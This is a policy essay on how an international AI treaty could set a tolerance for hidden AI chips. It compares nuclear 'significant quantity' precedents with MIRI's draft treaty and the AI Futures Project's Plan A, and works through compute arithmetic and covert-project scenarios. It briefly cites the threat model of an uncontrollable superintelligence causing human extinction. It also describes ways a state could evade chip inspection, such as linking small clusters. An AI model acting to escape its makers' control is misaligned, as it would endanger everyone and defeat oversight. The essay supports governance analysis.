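# How much hidden AI compute matters: enough to be dangerous, or enough to overtake the treaty's frontier

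## What a significant quantity is, and how arms control has set one

Governments limiting AI development by treaty would need a way to check one another's compliance. Software is easy to copy and hide, so much of the research on verification focuses on AI chips, the specialised processors that developers use to train advanced AI systems. A large training run takes thousands of these chips for months, few factories can make them, and they sit in data centres that inspectors can visit. No such treaty is in force, but researchers have described in some detail how inspections might work, borrowing a good deal from nuclear arms control.

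*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a procedure in which inspectors first locate the chips, either through declarations and site visits or by monitoring the factories. They would then watch the chips with security cameras or on-chip devices. Operators would keep a register of what their chips had done, and inspectors would check it, perhaps by re-running a sample of the work. The operator would then argue that the chip-hours left unverified were too few for a forbidden training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds the harder task of ruling out hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips.

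A count of AI chips will always leave some unaccounted for. Owners scrap broken chips and lose the paperwork, smugglers move others across borders, and some changed hands before anyone had a reason to track them. Someone must therefore decide how large a shortfall is serious. In arms control, this amount is called a significant quantity, and inspectors must be able to detect the disappearance of that much of a controlled item. An agreement also needs a tolerance, which is the number of chips that can be missing from the accounts before they are treated as failed. The tolerance must be smaller than the significant quantity, or a party could accumulate a significant quantity without exceeding the tolerance.

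The harm the missing chips could do depends partly on what everyone else is allowed to have. The cap is an agreement's limit on AI training or capability, and it may be fixed or rise on a schedule. The lawful frontier is the most capable AI that parties may have and use under the agreement. A defector is a party that secretly breaks the agreement.

Nuclear inspectors have also had to decide how much hidden material matters. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, lists checking nationwide inventories of dual-use items among the difficulties that nuclear and AI agreements plausibly share. He also expects states to be less willing to accept the burden of such checks for AI, at least while they consider it less dangerous than nuclear weapons. Two nuclear precedents are relevant to setting a threshold for AI compute, and they rest on different ideas of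 what makes a loss serious.

### The IAEA's eight kilograms

The older precedent comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons do not turn uranium and plutonium from their civil industries into bombs. The agency's standard agreement with these states defines the objective as "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of material, but does not quantify either phrase. An advisory group of safeguards experts supplied the numbers in 1977, and they are still in use. The group offered them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements, as the physicist Thomas Cochran recounts in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005).

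The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". This is more than a critical mass, the minimum needed to sustain a chain reaction, because it allows for losses during conversion and machining. The agency also gives a conversion time for each quantity, which is the time a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The estimate assumes that the state has already built its workshops, rehearsed the process with substitute metals, and made and tested every other component. The agency's detection goals, which Cochran quotes from an earlier edition of its glossary, are roughly based on those times. The goals apply in full to states that the agency has not yet cleared of undeclared nuclear activity.

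| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Either material in unirradiated compounds | as above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Either material in irradiated fuel | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

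This standard is absolute. Missing material is significant if it could make one bomb, however many bombs the state's neighbours have. The standard suits the treaty, which exists to prevent a state from getting its first weapon.

Inspectors use the significant quantity to decide when to become concerned. Cochran and Paine's *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (1995) describes a hypothetical small fuel plant that handles about 700 kg of plutonium a year. About 15 kg sticks in the process equipment every year, and the operator can measure that residue only to within about 10%. The uncertainty therefore grows by 1.5 kg a year and reaches 7.5 kg after five years. With a threshold of 8 kg, the IAEA would become seriously concerned only then, whereas with a threshold of 1 kg it would have to ask for a shutdown and clean-out within the first year.

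Plants that extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel are harder still to audit. Cochran puts the routine difference between their books and their measured stock at 0.5 to 1% of throughput. A pilot plant that processes 80 tonnes of fuel a year, about 1% of it plutonium, would be unable to account for between half and one significant quantity annually. He estimates that a state could remove one significant quantity from a large commercial plant in about a month without detection. Chips are discrete objects that can be counted, whereas plutonium left in a plant's pipes has to be estimated. The uncertainty in a chip count comes mainly from chips that were never recorded or have dropped out of the records.

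### Whether the figure is too high

Cochran and Paine, writing for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, used the example of their fuel plant to argue against the 8 kg figure. They wanted the IAEA to cut its thresholds roughly eightfold, to 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235. The Nagasaki bomb contained 6.1 kg of plutonium and yielded the equivalent of 20,000 tons of TNT. They estimated that the same design with a 3 kg core would still have yielded about 1,000 tons. American tests had produced yields of roughly that size from 1 to 2 kg of plutonium as early as 1951, and much of the relevant knowledge had since been published. Cochran and Paine also objected to the reasoning behind the 8 kg figure. Because a state can divert material from several places at once, they argued, the threshold should be well below the amount needed for one bomb, but the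 allowance for manufacturing losses raises it.

Bruno Pellaud, the head of the IAEA's safeguards department, wrote the agency's reply, which they reprint. He said the agency had reviewed the values repeatedly, each time weighing the mass and isotopic make-up of the material, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of inspection, and had found too little reason to change them. He added that inspectors have some chance of detecting the diversion of any amount, including amounts below 8 kg. The agency's spokesman, David Kyd, told the *Wall Street Journal* more bluntly that the IAEA had known for some time that the estimates were too high. But its member states set the benchmarks, he said, and a lower threshold could easily double the $68 million it spent each year on inspecting nuclear facilities.

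Weapons experts outside the agency disagreed with each other about lowering the plutonium figure. The physicist Richard Garwin thought it should fall at least to 4 kg. Carson Mark, who had run weapons design at Los Alamos for two decades, accepted that sophisticated designers could build a weapon with less than the official amount but doubted that terrorist groups could, and he called the announcement of a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake".

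The physics was hardly in dispute, then. The figure stayed at 8 kg because the cheat was assumed to be a beginner building a first bomb, and because the inspection budget was limited. The argument has changed little since. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium because it assumes a different adversary. If the IAEA also used 4 kg, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, on a budget that he describes as chronically short. He concedes that the present value leaves an arguable "hole" in the system. The hole is hard to deny under the agency's own definition, because if a competent state can build a bomb with 4 kg, the possibility of a bomb cannot be excluded at that amount. Critics and defenders disagree about how much material makes a bomb and what it costs to monitor for that amount, but both use an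 absolute standard, one that does not depend on how many bombs anyone else has.

A separate criticism of the detection goals is that they are based on how fast a cheat can work, without allowing for the time others need to respond. Cochran accepts the conversion time of 7 to 10 days for metal because he estimates that Los Alamos finished the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. A one-month detection goal is therefore too long to catch the work in progress. It is also far too short for diplomacy, because IAEA staff would barely have time to write their report, let alone take it through the agency's board to the Security Council.

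### Militarily significant violations

When American officials negotiated with the Soviet Union, they based their own standard mainly on the time to respond. Both sides already had thousands of warheads, so a threshold of one bomb would have been little use to them. A proposed treaty on fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that weapons need, faces a similar difficulty because some of its parties would hold large uninspected stocks for years to come. *Addressing Disparities in a Non-Discriminatory Fissile Material Treaty* (2023), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), therefore lists the meaning of "significant quantity" among the matters that negotiators would have to settle.

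The best-known version of the standard comes from the Senate hearings on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the two countries gave up a whole class of land-based missiles. Paul Nitze, a former ambassador and veteran arms negotiator, told senators that verification was effective if the United States would detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress* takes this wording from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's 1992 report on START, the treaty that reduced long-range nuclear forces. Secretary of State James Baker repeated the definition at the START hearings and added that inspectors should be able to detect patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk. His addition covers a gap in Nitze's test, which would otherwise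 let a country cheat through a series of small violations.

The State Department applied much the same test to New START, the successor treaty of 2010. In *The New START Treaty*, it asks whether the United States could detect significant Russian cheating "well before such an attempt became a threat to U.S. national security". Defense Secretary Robert Gates and senior commanders concluded that Russia could not achieve "militarily significant cheating" under the treaty, the Associated Press (2010) reported. Gates based this mainly on how the United States could respond, rather than on how well inspectors could detect cheating. If Russia exceeded the limits, the Pentagon could put submarines and bombers on higher alert and load them with extra warheads, according to the fuller account of his letter in Fox News (2015). The State Department's classified verification report likewise called the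 benefits of Russian cheating "questionable" because American forces were so large, according to The Washington Times (2010).

How large a violation must be to count as serious depends here on what forces the other side has left and what it can do with them in time. According to Hafemeister, the Senate's START report used an exchange model, a simulation of a nuclear war, to estimate which forces would survive with and without Soviet violations. A violation that barely changes the surviving force has little military significance, even if it clearly breaks the treaty.

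The INF record shows how much noncompliance such a standard can allow. A 1993 US government report listed six Soviet violations, including nearly 200 prohibited movements of missiles on their launchers, two missiles left at a base that should have had none, and ten days on which Soviet officials refused to let Americans X-ray missiles leaving a factory. Hafemeister judges none of the six militarily significant, compared with the 1,846 missiles destroyed. A seventh, "probable" violation was more awkward, because the Soviet Union had passed 72 undeclared missiles of a banned type to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. Under a threshold of one weapon, that would have been a grave breach. The US administration pressed for the missiles' destruction but told the Senate that it would not delay START over them.

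Hafemeister had served on the committee's staff and thought well of the treaties, but others at the time read Soviet conduct differently. Senator Jesse Helms expected cheating on a scale that would threaten the country. In 2010, The Washington Times reported, a senior Republican wondered why the United States had spent time and money on a treaty that it expected Russia to violate. A relative standard leaves room for such disputes because it requires a judgement about one's own capacity to respond as well as a count of the other side's weapons. The Heritage Foundation's *Verification and the New START Treaty* includes that judgement in its definition of effective verification, which depends partly on how hard it would be to deny a violator the benefits of the violation.

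An AI agreement could borrow from either precedent. Baker and colleagues mention both underlying fears, that advanced AI could make weapons of mass destruction easier to develop and that a state holding back alone could end up at a strategic disadvantage.

### From chips to training compute

Eight kilograms means something because engineers know roughly what 8 kg of plutonium can do. A number of missing chips needs the same kind of translation, and it goes by way of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training an AI system. One such operation is a FLOP, and proposed AI agreements commonly state their thresholds in FLOP. The conversion is a multiplication:

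FLOP = number of chips × effective speed of each chip × time

Effective speed is a chip's peak speed multiplied by its utilisation, the share of the peak that a real training run achieves. Computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. At 8-bit precision, which uses short, coarse numbers that are quick to process, an H100 peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 50% utilisation, its effective speed is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so one chip delivers about 3.15 × 10²² FLOP a year.

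A defector that hid 10,000 H100-equivalents and ran them for a year would get 10,000 × 3.15 × 10²², or about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 3,200 H100-equivalents over a year, or about 12,700 over three months. At 16-bit precision the chips would run at roughly half the speed, and scattering them over many sites might slow them further, because they would have to wait for data from one another.

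Because the formula includes time, a hidden chip is more like a hidden centrifuge, which keeps enriching uranium for as long as it runs, than a hidden lump of plutonium, which doesn't grow. Cochran quotes an estimate by Marvin Miller that a centrifuge plant able to make 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year would fit into about 500 square metres and draw less than 100 kilowatts. Inspectors who worry about such a plant ask how long it has been running. The same question applies to chips, because 1,000 of them hidden for ten years perform as many operations as 10,000 hidden for one. A tolerance stated in chips therefore has no definite meaning unless the agreement also states a period.

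The formula covers only the final training run. A research programme also uses compute for experiments, failed runs and operating the models it has already trained. A covert project (a defector's secret AI development on uncounted chips) would therefore need more compute than the formula gives, unless it could copy a recipe others had already worked out.

Under the absolute measure, the significant quantity is the compute needed to produce a named dangerous capability, regardless of what anyone else has. Under the relative measure, it is the compute a defector needs to overtake the lawful frontier before the other parties can respond.

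## The case for measuring by absolute danger

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research organisation, argues for something very close to the absolute measure, though it does not use the term. Its draft treaty would halt the advance of AI, possibly for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and restrict research into better methods. The treaty targets artificial superintelligence (ASI), which it defines as an AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

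### A harm that does not depend on who is ahead

The argument depends on whether an AI remains a tool. If it does, a government with better AI than its rivals has an advantage over them, so the size of its lead matters. But developers do not write an AI's goals by hand. Training adjusts hundreds of billions of internal numbers, and nobody can yet tell from those numbers what the system will do in a new situation. Scher and colleagues think that AI capable enough to take power from humans would plausibly cause human extinction, either deliberately or as a side effect of pursuing other goals. If they are right, the maker of a superintelligence is no safer than anyone else. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) claims that if anyone, anywhere builds superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe.

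On this view, the danger of a covert project depends on whether it reaches superintelligence, not on whether it starts ahead of or behind the lawful frontier. Likewise, Scher and colleagues argue that a treaty should not ignore chips already sold, even if new production will soon dwarf them, because "risk derives from the absolute number of unmonitored chips", not just from those chips' share of the world total. In *The Closing Window*, a later MIRI paper, Barnett (2026) also argues that governments might track most of the world's chips and still miss enough for a large training run.

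The IAEA's eight-kilogram threshold for plutonium rests on a similar idea, but Scher and colleagues want a stricter standard than the nuclear one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues compare a single superintelligence to a mass thermonuclear exchange, and conclude that the AI treaty must not fail even once.

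The argument depends on the premise that the maker would lose control of the AI. Someone who expected the maker to keep control would care a great deal about who built it first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree, but many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, and Scher and colleagues consider that enough to justify a halt. They also reject the hope that other countries could protect themselves with defensive technology. Some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, may permanently favour the attacker, and even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may have the new capability first.

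### From a capability to a number of chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, define a compute threshold as the quantity of compute above which a violation becomes possible. Inspectors must then control every combination of chips that exceeds it. The definition makes no reference to what other parties have, so it suits the absolute measure. Turning it into a count of missing chips takes several steps:

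1. Name the capability that the agreement exists to prevent.
2. Estimate the danger threshold, the training compute at which that capability would appear with current methods.
3. Lower the estimate by a safety margin, because better methods will produce the same capability with less compute. Methods improve by multiples, so the margin is a number to divide by.
4. Divide the result by the number of operations that one chip could perform for as long as the cheating might last.

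In symbols:

significant quantity = danger threshold ÷ safety margin ÷ (effective speed of one chip × duration of cheating)

Suppose negotiators put the danger threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, chose a tenfold margin and assumed that a defector could go undetected for two years. At 3.15 × 10²² FLOP a year per H100, the significant quantity would be 10²⁵ ÷ (2 × 3.15 × 10²²), or about 160 H100-equivalents. With a hundredfold margin, it would drop to about 16.

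### The thresholds in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft also uses the figure of sixteen H100-equivalents, but Scher and colleagues derive it differently, starting from limits on training. The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must submit its code and data in advance, use only methods on an approved list, and obtain written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission. People may keep using existing models, but may not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

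Governments would also have to register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and keep it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. At 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban begins. An unregistered cluster of this size could therefore carry out the small runs that the draft does not restrict, but a forbidden run would be impractically slow. According to the draft, a hidden cluster of 100 H100-equivalents would reach the ban threshold in 117 days, and one of 1,000 would reach it in less than 12.

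The limit of 16 chips applies to a single cluster, and the draft sets no tolerance for a whole country. Any number of smaller sets may stay outside the declared facilities, provided that their owners do not pool them, network them or use them for prohibited training. A defector that ignored those conditions and linked ten sets of 16 would have 160 chips, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 73 days if the links did not slow them down. Barnett lists training across many small sites among the ways such a treaty could fail. He suggests limiting the memory of unregistered clusters, lowering the permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. If the draft's ban were the basis for a national total, the significant quantity would be 16 chips for cheating that lasted two years, or 32 for cheating that lasted one.

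Scher and colleagues say they chose 16 partly because smaller clusters would be increasingly hard to find. They add that the treaty's technical body might have to lower the limit to eight. In the version of the treaty that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a footnote to *Article II* says that 16 is twice the limit the book describes as clearly safe, but is "likely still safe for some time yet".

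### Why the ban is far below existing models

The draft has no estimate of the danger threshold. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that nobody knows how much compute training a superintelligence, an automated AI researcher or any other notable dangerous capability would take. It says limiting capabilities directly would be preferable, but developers can measure them only after training, when it may be too late.

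They therefore work down from existing models that seem safe. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the ban starts somewhat below both. A training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, at least a hundred times the limit.

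MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake hard. It also argues that existing models may already be close to some of the capabilities it worries about, since AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. It adds that the treaty would take a year or two to come into force, and by then developers would get more from the same compute.

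Setting the ban too high would be much harder to correct than setting it too low. If it is too low, the world does without some useful AI until the parties raise it. If it is too high and somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model, Barnett expects that other states could not reliably verify that every copy is gone. A model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training can run on a few. Inspectors would then have to look for clusters of only a few chips, and an estimate of how much hidden compute matters would be far too high if it were based on training.

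This reasoning measures absolute danger, although it uses existing models as a reference point. MIRI contrasts its aim with that of someone worried about job losses, who might want to stop AI from advancing past the current frontier at all, because even a slight improvement could put people out of work. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence, which it hopes lies well above the best existing models. It sets its limit below those models only because it does not know how far above them superintelligence lies. If researchers could locate the danger threshold with confidence, MIRI's argument would allow the limit to rise towards it, whatever the frontier was at the time.

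### Sixteen chips or sixty-four

When MIRI presented the draft online, one commenter thought the limit of 16 chips was too low. The largest training runs then used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and had not caused a catastrophe, so the commenter proposed basing the limit on that figure. At 50% utilisation and 16-bit precision, 16 H100s would take 1,981 years to perform that many operations, far longer than anyone expects the treaty to last. The commenter would accept a hidden cluster that needed about 50 years to match the frontier models after a tenfold improvement in algorithms, which gave a limit of about 64 H100s.

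MIRI replied that most of the disagreement came from the different starting points, 10²⁴ FLOP and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It also recommended using the H100's 8-bit speed, which is twice as high. That correction alone would reduce the commenter's answer to 32.

The two limits are closer than the reasoning behind them. The commenter starts from a figure 500 times higher than MIRI's. The tenfold margin and the use of 50 years, where MIRI's arithmetic gives two, reduce the difference to a factor of two, and the slower chip speed doubles it to four (500 ÷ 10 ÷ 25 × 2). If the commenter had considered cheating over two years, the limit would have been about 1,600 chips, or 800 at the 8-bit speed. The choice of period matters as much as the estimate of danger, and neither side defended its choice of period in detail.

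Starting with the largest runs to date has some merit, because they are evidence that 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP was not enough for a catastrophe with the methods of the time. That evidence weakens as methods improve, however, and the commenter's margin is thin for a period of 50 years. Another reader pointed out that algorithms had improved by more than a factor of ten over the previous 50 years. At MIRI's rate of threefold a year, developers would exhaust a tenfold margin in about two years. The figure of 64 is safe only if the treaty almost stops research for half a century, or if the danger threshold is well above anything yet trained.

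### How far the estimate could be wrong

Both calculations need a way to estimate capability from compute, and the available methods are weak. Researchers have found "scaling laws" that relate training compute to how well a model predicts text it has not seen. As MIRI observes, nobody knows what level of prediction corresponds to a superintelligence, and the laws hold only while algorithms and data quality stay the same. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by training it further or letting it work longer on each problem. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, consider training compute one of the best indicators available but recommend using it as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with a procedure for updating it. An absolute tolerance relies more heavily on the compute figure, because inspectors cannot examine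 a model that a defector has trained in secret.

Existing proposals show how much people can disagree. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the training bans from four of them. The right-hand column below converts each ban into a number of chips, using the same effective speed as before.

| Proposal | Ban on training above | H100-equivalents needed to reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | about 32 |
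| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | about 320 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | about 32,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | about 32,000 |

Each of the four bans belongs to a different scheme with its own supporting rules, so they are not estimates of the same quantity. Still, a government that based its significant quantity on the ban would get a figure a thousand times larger from the loosest proposals than from the strictest.

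The safety margin is just as uncertain. MIRI's threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covered models released up to 2023. MIRI's newer *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of capability with the least compute, and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models with earlier ones of similar ability and found yearly factors from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, but it calls this method "quite unreliable". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions can change an estimate by almost a factor of ten.

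These differences compound. After two years of threefold annual progress, a run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could match what previously took 9 × 10²⁴, more than it took to train DeepSeek-R1. At a factor of 10 a year, it could match a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. At a factor of 60, it could match one of 3.6 × 10²⁷, beyond the 5 × 10²⁶ that the commenter gave for the largest runs of the time. At that rate, the ban would permit models more capable than any that existed when MIRI wrote it. Hidden chips would gain in the same way. After two years at the highest rate, a single H100 could do in about three days what previously took 16 of them two years.

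That last figure is probably too alarming. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many measured gains may result from developers' growing compute budgets, because some innovations help large training runs much more than small ones. A defector with a few dozen chips would then get much less from the field's progress than the headline rates suggest. The safety margin should depend on the size of the hidden cluster, because a single factor for all sizes may be too cautious for the smallest.

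### Which danger to name

A treaty against superintelligence must also cover AI that could build it. Barnett therefore calls a system "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause catastrophic harm, substantially help develop a system that does, or be modified to do either. An AI that could do the work of AI researchers would qualify. It might need much less training compute than a superintelligence, and developers may be tempted to build it because its danger is less obvious. Scher and colleagues likewise want to halt progress before such systems exist.

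The broader definition is hard to avoid if the aim is to prevent superintelligence, but it lowers the danger threshold by an amount that nobody can estimate. A treaty aimed at a narrower danger, such as help with biological weapons, would need a different threshold, and existing models that the draft leaves in use may already have some of that ability. The figure of eight kilograms of plutonium is disputed, but the people disputing it agree on what a bomb is. The AI measure is "absolute" only in that it ignores other countries' AI, so the treaty's parties would still have to negotiate which outcome they most want to prevent.

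### A number too small to verify

Enough caution at each step can produce a threshold too low for any inspector to enforce. MIRI concedes that clusters of 16 H100s probably cannot be monitored reliably, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the threshold falls, the search for hidden chips will fail before other controls do. One critic of the draft suggested that 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough for a superintelligence. A single H100 could supply that in 27 hours. The critic thought negotiators should design a treaty that does not depend on enforcing such a limit.

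MIRI first replies that a forbidden run on 16 chips would take two years, longer than any run so far, and that someone might discover it in that time. This argument is reasonable for a lone cluster of the maximum size, but it is much weaker for a state that has hidden 1,000 chips, which could finish the run in less than two weeks.

Restrictions on research are a more important part of the answer. If nobody is allowed to develop better methods, the danger threshold stops falling, so the tolerance need not keep shrinking. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, few enough for intelligence agencies to watch and inspectors to interview. The draft also lets the head of the treaty's technical body lower the thresholds immediately for 30 days if delay would be a security risk, after which the change needs approval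 from the United States and China. But a sudden advance might give no warning. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, saved as much compute as about two years of ordinary progress.

Barnett concludes that governments should act early. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, and he expects control through compute to become infeasible if one consumer chip can ever train a catastrophically dangerous model. On his account, if the tolerance for hidden compute is too small to verify, governments have waited too long, and raising it to a convenient size would not make the missing chips less dangerous.

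The reply is consistent, but it makes the chip count depend on verifying limits on research as well. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need some such limits. He also accepts that a state unwilling to open its military data centres might be just as unwilling to open a classified research programme. His main reassurance is that there are few leading researchers, and a government might struggle to recruit them for a secret project unnoticed.

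## The case for measuring by relative catch-up

A government that hides AI chips risks exposure because it hopes for an advantage over its rivals. It gains little if those rivals openly have better AI than the hidden chips can produce. Under a relative measure, missing chips are therefore serious only if they could let the defector overtake the lawful frontier before anyone stops it. Nitze used a similar test for the INF Treaty, which was whether the United States could respond in time to deny the other side the benefit of cheating.

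AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, makes the most detailed case of this kind in *AI 2040*, a scenario it released in July 2026. The scenario recommends Plan A, an agreement between the United States and China to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises the scenario's argument that people cannot hold off superintelligence for good but can slow it down until the world is ready. Unlike MIRI's draft, Plan A lets lawful AI keep improving under supervision. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that would give both countries time to make their systems safe without worrying that the other will race ahead.

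Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, applied the relative standard when a reader suggested destroying the chip factories and many existing chips as an alternative to Plan A. One drawback, he replied, was that a covert project with 100,000 hidden chips might then gain a geostrategic advantage, whereas it would gain little under the plan.

### How Plan A raises the lawful frontier

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text but speaks only for himself, explains the design in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips. Most existing chips sit in data centres too large to hide, and inspectors would trace the rest through sales records. Both countries would then move their chips into licensed data centres, where each could audit the other's work. Alexander says about 1.5% of existing chips might escape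 the search.

Companies would keep training better AI in these data centres, under a capability ceiling that rises at the same rate for both countries. In the mid-2030s, the ceiling would stop rising at about the level of the most brilliant humans. Researchers would then use AIs of that level to work out how to build a superintelligence safely. In the scenario, this would take until about 2040.

The plan also requires companies to publish their research, but not their trained models. A company that must share a better algorithm has less reason to invest in finding one. The AI Futures Project counts this as a benefit because it wants most progress to come from adding compute. Inspectors can keep chips in audited buildings, but anyone who learns of an algorithm can use it.

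### Half a million hidden chips

In one branch of the scenario, China signs the agreement and secretly breaks it. Its covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of those are used in AI research and development. The project has about 0.25% of the world's chips, and about one for every 200 used in AI research and development.

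One reader calculated that the branch implied the covert project would succeed in about 2044. The reader found this baffling because the agreement takes full effect in early 2030, only about a year before companies would otherwise have reached superintelligence. The dates below combine the reader's estimates with Alexander's account of the lawful programme.

| Level of AI | Lawful frontier under Plan A | Covert project |
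|---|---|---|
| Equal to top human experts | mid-2030s | about 2043 |
| Superintelligence | about 2040 | about 2044 |

The reader asked why one year of work should take the covert project more than ten years. The AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that the covert project has far less of it than a typical AI project.

A member of the team reported in the comments on Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026) that, even if China had prepared competently before the agreement, its covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading AI companies had at that point. The project would also struggle to use the lawful top-expert AIs for its research, because monitors would see its requests. The team's best estimate was a 10% chance that such a project would reach top-expert AI undetected before 2040. It gave the agreement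 itself about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously degrading by then.

The branch concludes that China would do better not to attempt a secret AI project. According to a passage that a reader quoted on the AI Futures Project's blog, the project would have to both stay hidden and progress fast enough to win, and the estimated chance of that is below 10%. The reader objected that China's real aim might be to slow America, in which case signing and cheating would benefit China even if the project failed. But signing alone would bring the slowdown, so the hidden chips would still have to offer enough of an advantage to justify the extra risk of cheating.

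These estimates are tentative. The team's members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and they say they remain substantially uncertain. They are very confident that no covert project could survive until 2040, but only because they expect new technology, such as reliable lie detectors, to expose it. Without that technology, they still think inspectors would very likely find a project of this size, but they are less sure.

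### Why compute has so much influence

Developers need compute to test ideas as well as to train the finished model. The covert project's half a million chips are plenty for a very large training run. *AI 2027*, the group's previous scenario, includes a fictional superhuman system called Agent-5. A reader commenting on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* put the compute behind it at 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP and asked how the new model accounted for that figure. At an effective 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each H100, the covert project could perform that many operations in about two and a half years. If it still needs 14 years, it must spend most of that time working out what to train.

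Progress in the model is evidently not proportional to compute. If it were, a project with one chip for every 200 in AI research would need 200 years, rather than the estimated 14, to do what the rest of the world does in one. A shorter estimate is plausible because the world's research chips belong to competing companies that repeat one another's experiments, and because the covert project can read what the others publish. The estimate depends heavily on how much these two factors help the project, and half a million chips would look much more dangerous if they helped twice as much.

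The time the project needs to reach superintelligence depends on its own chips and methods, but whether anyone else gets there first depends on the size of the lawful stock. Since every new chip goes to an audited data centre, the project's share of compute shrinks each year. If the lawful stock doubled every two years, the project's 0.25% would fall below 0.01% within a decade. The hidden chips would also wear out. One reader of *AI 2040* thought that most such chips break after about five years of use, and wondered whether the analysis had allowed for it. If that lifetime is right, a project without a secret source of replacements would lose most of its capacity long before it finished.

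### The measure as a formula

The relative measure compares two periods that both begin when the cheating starts. The catch-up time is how long the defector needs to reach the lawful frontier, which may itself be moving. The other period is how long the remaining parties need to detect the project and stop it. The following formula is a reconstruction of the reasoning behind Plan A:

significant quantity = smallest hidden stock for which catch-up time < detection time + response time

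Suppose that inspectors would need five years to find a covert project and governments would need another two to shut it down. A stock of 500,000 chips that needed 14 years to catch up would then fall below the significant quantity, while five million chips that could catch up in six years would exceed it. Under MIRI's ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, by contrast, about 32 chips would be significant if the cheating lasted a year.

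If the lawful frontier advances faster than the defector can, the defector never catches up, and its hidden stock is not significant at that size. A larger stock shortens the catch-up time, but it also tends to shorten the detection time, because big projects need more power, buildings and staff. A government might therefore do best with a medium-sized project that is fast enough to be useful and small enough to hide. A threshold based only on the largest possible project could miss such a project.

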